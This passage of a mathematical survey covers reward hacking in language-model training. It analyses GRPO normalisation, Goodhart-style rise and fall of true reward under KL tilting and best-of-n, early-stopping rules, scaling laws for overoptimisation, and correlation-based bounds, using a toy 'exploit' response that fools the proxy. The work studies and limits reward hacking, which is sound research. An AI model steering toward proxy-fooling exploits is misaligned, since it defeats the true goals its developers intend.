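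A proxy reward can safely omit rooms if their combined value is no larger than the smallest gap between two different proxy totals. Skalse and colleagues suggest that, intuitively, leaving out details is fine if together they matter less than any one detail that remains, but this isn't quite enough. Suppose the true rewards for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are (3, 2, 1.5) and the proxy rewards are (3, 2, 0). The kitchen is worth less than either of the other rooms, but cleaning the bedroom and kitchen has a higher true reward than cleaning the attic (3.5 against 3) and a lower proxy reward (2 against 3). The smallest gap between proxy totals here is 1, which is less than the kitchen's value of 1.5.

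### Rules that link one answer to another

Some goals concern several answers at once, such as "use the same language for every prompt, whichever language that is". No reward that scores each answer separately can express this goal. Suppose two prompts can each be answered in English (E) or French (F), and let J be a policy's value. Because the answers are scored separately, J(EE) + J(FF) = J(EF) + J(FE). If EE and FF both have the highest possible value, the inconsistent policies EF and FE must have it too.

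Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give an example with the same structure: an agent must choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. They call such a task a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses it if the acceptable policies tie for the highest value and all others score lower. In a looser version, the acceptable policies can differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable one. This makes "use English for at least one of the two prompts" expressible, since a point for each English answer gives EE 2, EF and FE 1, and FF 0. The same-language rule remains inexpressible because EE and FF have the same combined value as EF and FE, so they can't both beat EF and FE.

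*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) calls this the entailment case, to distinguish it from another counterexample by Abel and colleagues in which the acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. If we treat each response as a single action and every prompt has positive probability, only the entailment case can occur.

When one policy answers many prompts, rewards can no longer express every set of acceptable policies. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a set of policies is the set of optimal policies for some reward exactly when one can describe it by listing the allowed actions in each state. For two prompts with two answers each, there are three non-empty lists per prompt, so rewards can express 9 of the 15 non-empty sets of deterministic policies, and for three such prompts, 27 of 255. With a single prompt, a reward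 can express any set of acceptable responses by giving 1 to those in the set and 0 to the rest.

Abel and colleagues found a similar pattern in small, randomly generated environments, most with four states and three actions. They sampled 200 sets of acceptable policies for each setting and used linear programming to look for a suitable reward for each set. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another.

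Another example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state records the agent's position but not its earlier moves. On a prefix tree, a reward can require a whole response to be in one language, because each prefix records the earlier tokens. But one prompt's tree does not record what the model wrote for another prompt.

The occupancy measure also loses this information. An even mixture of EE and FF, an even mixture of EF and FE, and a policy that tosses a new coin for each prompt all have the same occupancy measure. For a single prompt, a stationary policy can reproduce a mixture's distribution of responses exactly. With two prompts, it reproduces the distribution for each prompt but not the correlation between the responses.

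If consistency is the true goal, every non-trivial proxy that scores answers separately has an inversion. Suppose the proxy scores English higher than French on the first prompt. Changing FF to EF then raises the proxy value but makes the answers inconsistent. The same argument works with the languages or the prompts swapped.

A designer could instead score both answers together. If the model still writes them independently, with probabilities q₁ and q₂ of using English, the chance that both are in the same language is q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂). This is 1 for "always English" and for "always French", but 0.5 for the policy halfway between them. Value is no longer linear in the occupancy measure, so the theorems of Skalse and colleagues don't apply. Putting both questions into one prompt restores linearity, because the pair of answers becomes a single response on one tree.

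### Normalising rewards prompt by prompt

The training algorithm may change the reward's scale even when that scale is right on every prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method introduced in 2024 with the DeepSeekMath model, samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

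The subtraction acts as an offset b(x), so it is harmless. The division gives each prompt its own scale. The usual reason for this, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is to make updates independent of each prompt's range of rewards. This would correct a proxy that exaggerates every gap on one prompt, but it also erases real differences in importance. If a right answer is worth 10 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the model answers both equally well, the two prompts have the same influence after division.

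*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes such a cancellation. Its method multiplies pass/fail rewards by a prompt-dependent factor. This scales the rewards' standard deviation by the same factor, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation preserves the factor.

For pass/fail rewards, one can write down the objective that GRPO pursues. Let p be the pass rate on a prompt, R the reward of a sampled response (1 or 0), and ∇ the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The calculation by Davis and Recht (2025) in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* runs as follows:

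1. The gradient of the pass rate is ∇p = E(R · ∇ log π(y | x)), where the average is over the model's own responses.
2. The average of ∇ log π(y | x) is zero, so replacing R with R − p changes nothing.
3. A pass/fail reward has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), so after the division the average update is ∇p / √(p(1 − p)).
4. The derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so this update is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p.

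GRPO therefore optimizes the average of arcsin √p over prompts, up to a constant factor. Without the division, it would optimize the average pass rate p. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also states the arcsin result and notes that it appeared earlier in work on REINFORCE-Ada.

The transformation doesn't change the order of policies when there is only one prompt, because arcsin √p rises whenever p does, but it can reverse the order of two policies when there are two equally likely prompts.

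| Pass rates on the two prompts | Average pass rate | Average of arcsin √p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 0.24, 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 1, 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| 0.76, 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.06 |

The transformed objective favours the policy with equal pass rates in the first pair of rows and the one with unequal rates in the second, so it doesn't consistently favour even performance. In both pairs, the favoured policy has the lower average. The curve is steepest near 0 and 1, so a given gain in pass rate raises the objective most when it moves a prompt off zero or brings it all the way to 100%.

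This inversion also differs in kind from those in the impossibility theorem, because arcsin √p isn't linear in the response probabilities. But at any moment in training, GRPO makes the same update as a linear proxy with scale 1/√(p(1 − p)) on each prompt. The scale changes with the pass rate p as the model learns. It is 2 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1%.

These figures assume that the group's mean and standard deviation equal the true ones, and that the algorithm doesn't add its usual small constant ε to the denominator. Real groups are small, and when the pass rate is 1%, most contain no correct answers and so produce no update. Davis and Recht also derive the exact objective for groups of any size. By their formula, for groups of eight with ε close to zero, the scale at a 1% pass rate is only about 1.4 times the scale at 50%, instead of five times. The first inversion in the table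 still holds, but narrowly, with transformed averages of 0.52 and 0.55. A larger ε brings the objective closer to the plain average.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends dividing by each prompt's standard deviation as a way to adapt updates to local curvature, but it also describes two methods that keep a common scale. The first divides by one standard deviation for the whole batch of prompts, which changes the size of an update but not the relative weight of the prompts. The second draws each prompt with a probability proportional to its standard deviation and then divides by that standard deviation. These two factors cancel on average, so the method follows the gradient of the plain pass rate if its running estimates of the standard deviations are accurate.

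The practical importance of all this is less clear. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about one billion parameters for 80 steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Removing both the division and an adjustment for response length gave accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. These differences were no larger than the variation between runs, and the paper includes the caveat that every variant was still improving at this scale and length of training.

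Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transformation to the plain pass rate, but point out that a sufficiently expressive model with perfect optimisation would reach a pass rate of 1 on every prompt under all of them. The ranking of (0.5, 0) and (0.24, 0.24) matters only if training stops early or if getting better at one prompt makes the model worse at another.

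## What happens to the geometric explanation of Goodhart's law?

The geometric explanation still works on a prefix tree, where it reduces to a covariance between true and proxy returns. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski and colleagues explain it by the shape of the occupancy polytope. Training on a proxy raises the true reward until the policy reaches a boundary, where it has to change direction and may start to lose true reward. On a tree, the loss begins when higher proxy returns no longer go with higher true returns among the remaining responses. Under a KL penalty, the policy never reaches a boundary, but the true reward can still gradually stop rising and start to fall.

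### Steepest ascent and the stopping rule

The argument concerns an optimiser that always moves the occupancy measure in the direction that raises the proxy value fastest per unit of distance. The occupancy measure must stay within the flat surface that contains the polytope, so Karwowski and colleagues first project each reward onto that surface. They then measure the difference between two rewards as the angle between their projections, which is zero exactly when the rewards order all policies identically.

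The optimiser starts inside the polytope and moves straight along the projected proxy. If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°, the true reward rises too. When the optimiser reaches a face, it continues along the face in the direction closest to the proxy, which may lower the true reward. Because the polytope is convex, each turn also reduces the proxy value gained per unit of distance. The path therefore points further from the proxy after each turn, and later segments carry more risk of lowering the true reward.

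This leads to a rule for stopping early. Let φ be the angle between a step and the projected proxy, and suppose the designer knows only that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy. The least favourable true reward then makes an angle of φ + θ with the step, and it falls if this exceeds 90°. That happens exactly when cos φ < sin θ, so the optimiser should stop before the first step that meets this condition. In terms of values, the condition is

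(J₂(π′) − J₂(π)) / ‖F_π′ − F_π‖ < sin θ · ‖M R₂‖

where the step goes from π to π′, M R₂ is the projected proxy and ‖·‖ is length. (The printed algorithm has the inequality the wrong way round, and would stop before its first step.)

Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory on small grid worlds, randomly generated environments and trees. They drew pairs of random rewards, used one as the true reward and blended it with the other in varying proportions to make proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. Given the correct angle, the stopping rule prevented every such fall, but the average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% in the random environments to about 44% in a grid world with a cliff. The loss arises because the rule stops training once any true reward within the angle θ of the proxy could fall, even though most of them would have kept rising.

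In the tree environment, TreeMDP, the average loss was 21% with one training method and 20% with the other, over 1,920 runs each. The medians were only about 9% and 10%, so a minority of runs account for much of the loss. TreeMDP is not a finite prefix tree, because half of its leaves loop back to the root. Its occupancy polytope is still a simplex, since a deterministic policy repeats a single path whose last edge belongs to no other path. But a looping path collects its rewards repeatedly, and with nine steps and γ = 0.99, its total is more than ten times what one pass would earn. A finished text cannot collect rewards this way, so the losses are at most a rough guide to language models.

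### Removing responses one at a time

Steepest ascent is easy to follow on a simplex if distance is measured between lists of response probabilities, as in the response-level bandit. The probabilities must sum to 1, so the steepest direction changes the probability of each response y at the rate

G₂(y) − (average of G₂ over the remaining responses)

where G₁ and G₂ are the true and proxy returns. From a uniform start, the response with the lowest proxy return reaches zero first. Its removal raises the average, so it never comes back. Among the remaining responses, differences in probability stay proportional to differences in proxy return, so the one with the lowest proxy return is always the next to go.

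The slope of the true value is the sum of these rates, each multiplied by the true return of its response. This sum equals the number of remaining responses times the covariance of G₁ and G₂ among them, with each response weighted equally. The covariance is the average product of the two returns' deviations from their means, and it is positive when responses with high proxy returns tend to have high true returns.

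For example, suppose four responses have proxy returns 0, 1, 2 and 3 and true returns 0, 2, 3 and 1.

| Probabilities | Proxy value | True value | Covariance among remaining responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0, 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 2.33 | 1.83 | −0.33 |
| 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 2.67 | 1.67 | −0.50 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | none left to compare |

The true value peaks exactly where the path meets its first boundary, as the geometric account predicts. At first the proxy is useful because it identifies the worst response. Once that response is gone, the proxy mainly favours the last response over two better ones.

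### A path that never meets a boundary

Language models don't start from a uniform distribution over texts, and developers usually add the KL penalty described earlier. With β for the strength of the penalty and λ = 1/β for the strength of optimisation, the optimal policy is

p_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(λG₂(y)) / Z(λ)

where Z(λ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is exponential tilting. Every response that starts with a positive probability keeps one at every finite λ, so the path stays off the boundary.

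The slope of the true value takes two steps to derive. Differentiating the logarithm of p_λ(y) gives

d/dλ log p_λ(y) = G₂(y) − E_λ(G₂)

where E_λ is the average under p_λ. The derivative of p_λ(y) is p_λ(y) times this expression, so

d/dλ E_λ(G₁) = Σ_y p_λ(y) · G₁(y) · (G₂(y) − E_λ(G₂)) = Cov_λ(G₁, G₂)

The true value therefore rises exactly when the covariance of G₁ and G₂ under the current policy is positive. Replacing G₁ with G₂ shows that the slope of the proxy value is the variance of G₂, which is never negative.

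Suppose a model gives a useless answer with probability 0.5, a good answer with probability 0.499 and an exploit, which fools the proxy, with probability 0.001. The true returns of these three answers are 0, 1 and −1, and their proxy returns are 0, 1 and 2.

| Strength λ | Probability of exploit | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 0.89 | 0.86 |
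| 2.73 | 2.8% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 9.7% | 1.08 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 44.6% | 1.45 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 85.7% | 1.86 | −0.71 |

At first the covariance is about 0.25, because nearly all the variation is between useless and good answers. By λ = 6 it is about −0.49, because the useless answers have almost disappeared and the remaining variation is mostly between good answers and the exploit, which the two rewards rank in opposite orders. If the exploit's initial probability were one in a million, the true value would peak later, at λ ≈ 6.2, and higher, at 0.996, but it would still end up close to −1 because the exploit has the highest proxy return.

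From the same starting point, steepest ascent over response probabilities instead moves probability directly from useless answers to the exploit, so the true value falls from the start. The two paths differ because they are based on different measures of distance. For a small change d in the response probabilities, the KL divergence is approximately ½ Σ_y d(y)²/p(y), so adding much probability to a rare response produces a large divergence. Under this measure of distance, tilting is itself the path of steepest ascent, and the cosine of the angle between two rewards is their correlation under the current policy.

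Karwowski and colleagues' experiments use two training methods, one of which follows a tilting path on a finite tree with γ = 1. This method adds α times the entropy of the next-action distribution to the reward in every state. On a tree, these entropies, weighted by the probability of reaching each prefix, add up to the entropy of the whole response. The optimal policy therefore gives each response y a probability proportional to exp(G₂(y)/α), which is a uniform distribution over responses tilted by G₂. The method only approximates the sharp turns in the geometric argument, but the covariance rule describes it exactly on a tree.

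### When the true reward can't fall

If a proxy has no inversions between fixed responses, the true value never falls along a tilting path. To see this, write the covariance as a sum over pairs of responses:

Cov_λ(G₁, G₂) = Σ_(pairs y, y′) p_λ(y) · p_λ(y′) · (G₁(y) − G₁(y′)) · (G₂(y) − G₂(y′))

Without inversions, the last two factors never have opposite signs, so no term is negative. Such a proxy can still be hackable over all policies, as in the earlier example of responses A, B and C (true returns 1, 0.4 and 0; proxy returns 1, 0.9 and 0), but no two policies on the same tilting path form an inversion.

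The condition is also necessary for the result to hold for every reference policy. If two responses form an inversion, a reference policy that splits nearly all its probability about equally between them starts with a negative covariance. For a particular reference policy, an inversion may do no harm until λ is large, as with the exploit.

The result extends to many prompts. A KL penalty with the same β for every prompt tilts the responses to each prompt separately, and the slope of the true value is the average of the covariances within prompts. If no prompt has an inversion between its own responses, every covariance is non-negative, even if the proxy gives too much weight to some prompts. The earlier inversions caused by unequal scales are between policies that do not lie on the same tilting path.

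This safety depends on the path the policy follows, and ordinary gradient ascent can take a different one. Suppose that each response has its own adjustable logit and training has no KL penalty. The gradient for the logit of y is p(y) · (G₂(y) − J₂), so a response's logit changes faster when the response is common. Suppose also that the proxy return of B is raised from 0.9 to 0.95, and that the starting policy writes A 5% of the time, B 94% and C 1%. The average proxy return is 0.943, so the logits of A and B both rise. But B's rises more than twice as fast, so A loses probability. The true value falls at first, even though the proxy ranks all three responses correctly. The loss is small, because the starting value is 0.426 and always writing B would still give 0.4.

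The proxy's variance also limits the speed of training. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so a proxy that barely distinguishes between likely responses can't raise the true value quickly as λ increases. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for gradient training of language models. The time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the proxy's variance to the power −1/3, with the variance taken over the initial policy's responses and averaged across prompts. Cutting this variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the lower bound on training time tenfold.

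They also prove, for policies with one logit per response, that a proxy with perfect pairwise accuracy can be arbitrarily slower at raising the true reward than one that gets nearly every pair wrong. The inaccurate proxy can succeed by separating a few important responses from the rest. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy sometimes produced better results than training on the true reward, because the proxy had higher variance.

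Dividing a proxy by 10 lowers its variance but doesn't change the sequence of policies along a tilting path. λ must only be 10 times larger to reach the same policy. The height of the true reward's peak therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between responses' proxy scores. The proxy's overall scale affects only how far along the path training gets for a given penalty or number of steps.

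### The angle depends on the description

The angle in the stopping rule changes when we describe the same text task as a token-level process instead of a bandit. For example, suppose two rewards have return vectors (2, 0, 0, −2) and (1, 1, −1, −1) over the four responses aa, ab, ba and bb. In the bandit description, no projection is needed because both vectors average zero. Their inner product is 4 and their lengths are √8 and 2, so the cosine is 0.71 and the angle is 45°. In token-level occupancy coordinates without discounting, the angle is 60°.

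The reason is that responses with a common prefix share coordinates. Let E be the matrix whose columns are the corners of the occupancy polytope, one per response. If the response probabilities change by d, with entries that sum to zero, the occupancy measure changes by Ed. The squared length of this change is

‖Ed‖² = dᵀ C d, where C = EᵀE

Each entry of C is the inner product of two corners. At γ = 1, this is the number of tokens in the common prefix of the two responses, so C can be called the common-prefix matrix. With discounting, a common prefix of k tokens gives 1 + γ² + … + γ^(2(k−1)) instead. The matrix for the four responses at γ = 1 is below.

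| | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ab | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ba | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| bb | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the bandit, C is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The steepest direction for a return vector G is the d that solves

C d = G − m

where the constant m, subtracted from every entry, makes d sum to zero. The projected reward is Ed. The inner product of two projected rewards is d₁ᵀ C d₂, which equals d₁ · G₂ because the constant drops out. For the two rewards above, the calculation runs as follows:

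1. The steepest direction for (2, 0, 0, −2) is (4/3, −2/3, 2/3, −4/3), and the squared length of the projected reward is 16/3.
2. The steepest direction for (1, 1, −1, −1) is (1/3, 1/3, −1/3, −1/3), and the squared length is 4/3.
3. The inner product of the projected rewards is 4/3.
4. The cosine is (4/3) / √(16/3 × 4/3) = 1/2, so the angle is 60°.

The token-level description gives more weight to differences between responses that share a prefix, because their corners are closer together. The first reward distinguishes aa from ab and ba from bb, but the second doesn't, so the two rewards look less alike. The angle also depends on details that have no effect on the choice of text. A compulsory end token after every response would change it to about 55°. With the same return vectors, the angle is 62° when γ = 0.9 and 72° when γ = 0.5. Only angles of 0° and 180° are the same in every description,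 because they mean that the two rewards order all policies identically or in reverse.

Moving from a bandit to a token-level process can even turn an acute angle obtuse. Let the true return vector be (2, 0, 0, −2) and the proxy's be (1, 3, −3, −1). The angle is 72° when the problem is treated as a bandit and 101° when it is treated as a token-level process. From a uniform policy, steepest ascent on the proxy in the bandit moves the probabilities in the direction (1, 3, −3, −1), and the true value rises. At the token level, it moves them in the direction (−1/3, 5/3, −5/3, 1/3), and the true value falls because this direction favors changing the second token, where the proxy is wrong, over changing the first, where it is right.

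The description also affects where early stopping halts. Suppose the proxy is (2, 0, 0, −2), the true reward is (1, 1, −1, −1), and the designer knows the exact angle between them.

| | Bandit | Token-level process |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping threshold, sin θ | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Cosine for the step after the first boundary | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Policy at which the rule stops (aa, ab, ba, bb) | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 0.5, 0.125, 0.375, 0 |
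| True value there (best possible is 1) | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Both versions stop at the first boundary, but at different policies. Neither needed to stop, since continuing leads to "always aa", which is the best policy under the proxy and one of the best under the true reward. Measuring the angle on return vectors and then applying the rule to token-level occupancies would also be a mistake, because it would set the threshold at 0.71 when the guarantee requires 0.87.

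The result for proxies without inversions doesn't depend on the description. An electrical analogy gives a short proof for γ = 1. Suppose each edge of the tree is a one-ohm resistor, and the end of each response is held at a voltage equal to its proxy return. Let d(y) be the current entering at response y. The current through an edge is the sum of d over the responses below it, so the voltage drop from y to the root is the sum over all y′ of C(y, y′) · d(y′). The currents therefore satisfy the equation for the steepest direction, with m as the voltage at the root.

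If one response is at voltage 1 and the others are at 0, current enters at the first and can leave only at the others. Summing these patterns shows that steepest ascent moves probability between pairs of responses, always from the one with the lower proxy return to the one with the higher. Without inversions, no transfer lowers the true value. The same argument applies to the remaining tree after some responses are removed. In the four-response example, a transfer has weight 5/12 if the two responses share their first token and 1/12 if they don't. In the bandit, every pair has weight 1/4.

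### Choosing the best of several samples

Best-of-n sampling uses a proxy without training the model on it. The model generates n responses, and the response with the highest proxy score is selected. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies how true reward rises and then falls as n grows. It treats this as a winner's curse, in which the proxy is more likely to overrate the winner when there are more samples.

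Let u be a response's percentile by proxy score among the reference policy's responses, from 0 to 1. If no single response is very likely, u is roughly uniform. The chance that all n samples fall below u is uⁿ, so the winner's percentile has density

n·u^(n−1) = n · exp((n − 1) · log u)

Best-of-n is therefore exponential tilting with the logarithm of the percentile, log u, as the reward and n − 1 as the strength. The covariance rule still applies, with log u in place of the proxy return. Since log u rises with the proxy score, increasing n never lowers the true value if the proxy has no inversions. Khalaf and colleagues derive an equivalent condition for the best n. They also state the covariance rule for "soft" best-of-n, which picks one of the n samples at random, with probabilities that rise with their scores.

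Best-of-n uses only the proxy's ranking, so it doesn't matter how far the exploit's score exceeds that of a good answer. In the exploit example, the true value is 2 · 0.999ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ − 1. It peaks at 0.98 with eight samples, compared with 0.88 on the tilting path. It falls back to its starting value of 0.50 with about 290 samples and to −0.26 with 1,000.

Khalaf and colleagues also claim that, for any bounded true reward, the true value either always moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. This is wrong. One counterexample is a true return that is 1 for responses between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 0.0001%, and 0 for all others.

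| Samples n | True value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.00 |

The proof relies on a theorem that limits how often an average can change sign as n varies, but applies it to a function that itself changes with n, which the theorem doesn't allow. The claim does hold for best-of-n and tilting if the true return has at most one peak when responses are listed in order of proxy score. The theorem then applies to the true return minus any constant c. This difference changes sign at most twice along the list, so the true value crosses the level c at most twice.

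Their test for whether the true value will rise or fall at first also needs correcting. It uses the slope of the true return among the lowest-scoring responses, but optimisation starts from the reference policy, where the initial slope depends on all the responses. If the true return dips slightly among the lowest-scoring responses and climbs steadily after that, the test predicts an initial decline, but the true value rises.

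These corrections matter for HedgeTune, the method Khalaf and colleagues propose, which uses a sample of true rewards to find the setting where the slope is zero. If there are several peaks, HedgeTune may select the wrong one. Their experiments suggest that a single peak is common in practice. They used a large reward model as the true reward and trained small proxies on its preferences, corrupting 25% of the labels in some runs. Each proxy then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell, and tuning the method avoided the fall. In others the proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start, and the best choice was not to optimise at all.

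Some methods use the proxy before the response is finished. *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) saves computation by growing a tree of partial responses and dropping the low-scoring branches. Qiu, Lu and colleagues found that ordinary reward models are poor at scoring partial responses, because the score of the first third of a response had little correlation with the score of the whole. A misleading partial score can therefore eliminate a whole branch even when there are no inversions between complete responses. TreeBoN instead scores prefixes with the log ratios of a DPO model, which in the ideal case derived earlier estimate how well the response is likely to turn out.

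### Measured curves

The standard measurements of the rise and fall come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preferences. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold reward followed

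best-of-n: d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β·log d)

where α and β are fitted constants (β here is not the penalty strength). The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this form using data for up to 1,000 samples and then checked that it predicted results for up to 60,000. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which follows from the density above. It is only about 10 at n = 60,000.

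The covariance rule explains why the square root appears. When λ is small, the gain in true value is about λ · Cov(G₁, G₂), while the KL divergence is about λ² · Var(G₂)/2, both under the reference policy. Eliminating λ gives

gain ≈ √(2·KL) · Cov(G₁, G₂) / √Var(G₂)

The gain is therefore proportional to d at first. If the two returns had a joint normal distribution under the reference policy, tilting would shift their averages but leave the covariance unchanged, and the gain would stay proportional to d indefinitely. A finite tree has a highest proxy return, so the proportionality ends as the policy concentrates on the responses that have it. The formula also gives a finite slope at d = 0, whereas the fitted curve for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope there. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curve probably doesn't hold near the origin.

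"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, and warned against using KL to compare methods. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score reached at a given KL divergence but didn't improve the gold score, so its effect on the gold score resembled stopping early. The paper cautions that this result may depend on its training settings. Exact tilting would give the highest possible proxy score for each KL divergence, but the penalty result shows that a higher proxy score at the same divergence need not bring a higher true reward.

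*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the curves to DPO and similar methods. It fit the reinforcement learning formula to win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of gold reward, with half the error of a quadratic fit in the KL divergence. Correcting for response length did not remove the eventual decline and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped but had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, the true returns of different responses are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and a prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain over the reference policy is at most

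σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of them relevant to a given prompt. The best of m independent normal draws exceeds the average by roughly σ√(2 log m). Aouad and colleagues construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the bound, even when some preference labels are wrong. They therefore recommend increasing the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

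Tests of the law used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance, for both best-of-n and tilting. With p = 1, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the ceiling by only about 8%. The model behind the law treats responses as unrelated, as in a bandit with no structure. But texts that share a long prefix often have similar quality, so one comparison can be informative about many of them.

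The bound levels off as K grows, but it doesn't predict that the true reward will fall. The true reward falls only if its covariance with the proxy turns negative among the responses that the proxy scores highest, and the amount of data doesn't determine whether that happens.

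## What do guarantees based on correlation and divergence from a reference policy become?

On a prefix tree, these guarantees reduce to a single inequality about complete responses. It limits how far the true reward can fall behind the proxy, given their correlation under the reference policy and the new policy's divergence from it. This inequality covers any policy, however it was trained, while the covariance rule covers only one path of policies. The inequality uses the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which grows much faster than KL divergence when a rare response becomes common.

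### A definition based on correlation

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true goal over a familiar range of behaviour. They represent that behaviour with a base policy, which for a language model is the reference policy. A reward is an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true value than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if this occurs for at least one policy that maximises it.

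This definition excludes the negative of the true reward, which nobody would choose as a proxy, and is much more lenient than the definition of Skalse and colleagues. On a tree with one prompt, a correlated proxy is hackable under the new definition exactly when some response with the highest proxy return has a true return below the reference policy's average. The proxy in the example with responses A, B and C is not hackable, because it scores A, the best response, highest. The proxy in the exploit example is hackable, because always writing the exploit has a true return of −1, below the reference policy's 0.498.

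The main theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues measures gains over the base policy in standard deviations, σ₁ for the true reward and σ₂ for the proxy:

(true gain)/σ₁ ≥ (1/r) · ( (proxy gain)/σ₂ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

Here χ² is the divergence between the occupancy measures of the new policy and the base policy. For distributions p and q, it is the sum of (p − q)²/q, so q must be positive wherever p is. The theorem suggests maximising the proxy value minus a penalty of σ₂ · √(1 − r²) · √χ², which is smaller when the proxy is better correlated with the true reward.

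### The bound for complete responses

A version for complete responses takes only a few lines to derive. Shift and scale the true and proxy returns so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and call the results Z₁ and Z₂. Let c be their correlation. For a new policy with response probabilities p(y), let

w(y) = p(y)/π_ref(y) − 1

be the relative change in the probability of y. The average of w² under the reference policy is the χ² divergence. For any quantity Z with a reference average of zero, the new average is E_p(Z) = E_ref(w · Z).

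Now write Z₁ = c · Z₂ + D, where D is the part of the true return that the proxy can't predict linearly. D has mean 0 and variance 1 − c², and it is uncorrelated with Z₂. Averaging under the new policy gives

E_p(Z₁) = c · E_p(Z₂) + E_ref(w · D)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term is no larger in size than the root mean square of w times that of D. Therefore

E_p(Z₁) ≥ c · E_p(Z₂) − √((1 − c²) · χ²)

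In the exploit example, the correlation is about 0.98. A policy that always writes the exploit raises its probability from 0.001 to 1, so the χ² divergence is 1/0.001 − 1 = 999, while the KL divergence is only log 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats. The proxy value rises by 2.99 standard deviations, and the bound on the true gain is 2.93 − 5.94 = −3.01 standard deviations. This corresponds to a true value of −1.01, close to the actual −1.

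The bound also follows the rise and fall of the true value along the tilting path.

| Policy | KL | χ² | Guaranteed true value | Actual true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| λ = 2 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| λ = 2.73 | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| λ = 4 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| λ = 6 | 2.77 | 199 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| always the exploit | 6.91 | 999 | −1.01 | −1.00 |

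Between λ = 4 and λ = 6, KL triples but χ² rises twentyfold. The penalty term stays large even if the exploit is rarer. If the exploit's initial probability were one in a million, the correlation would be 0.99998, but the χ² divergence of always writing it would be about a million, so the penalty term would still be about 6 standard deviations.

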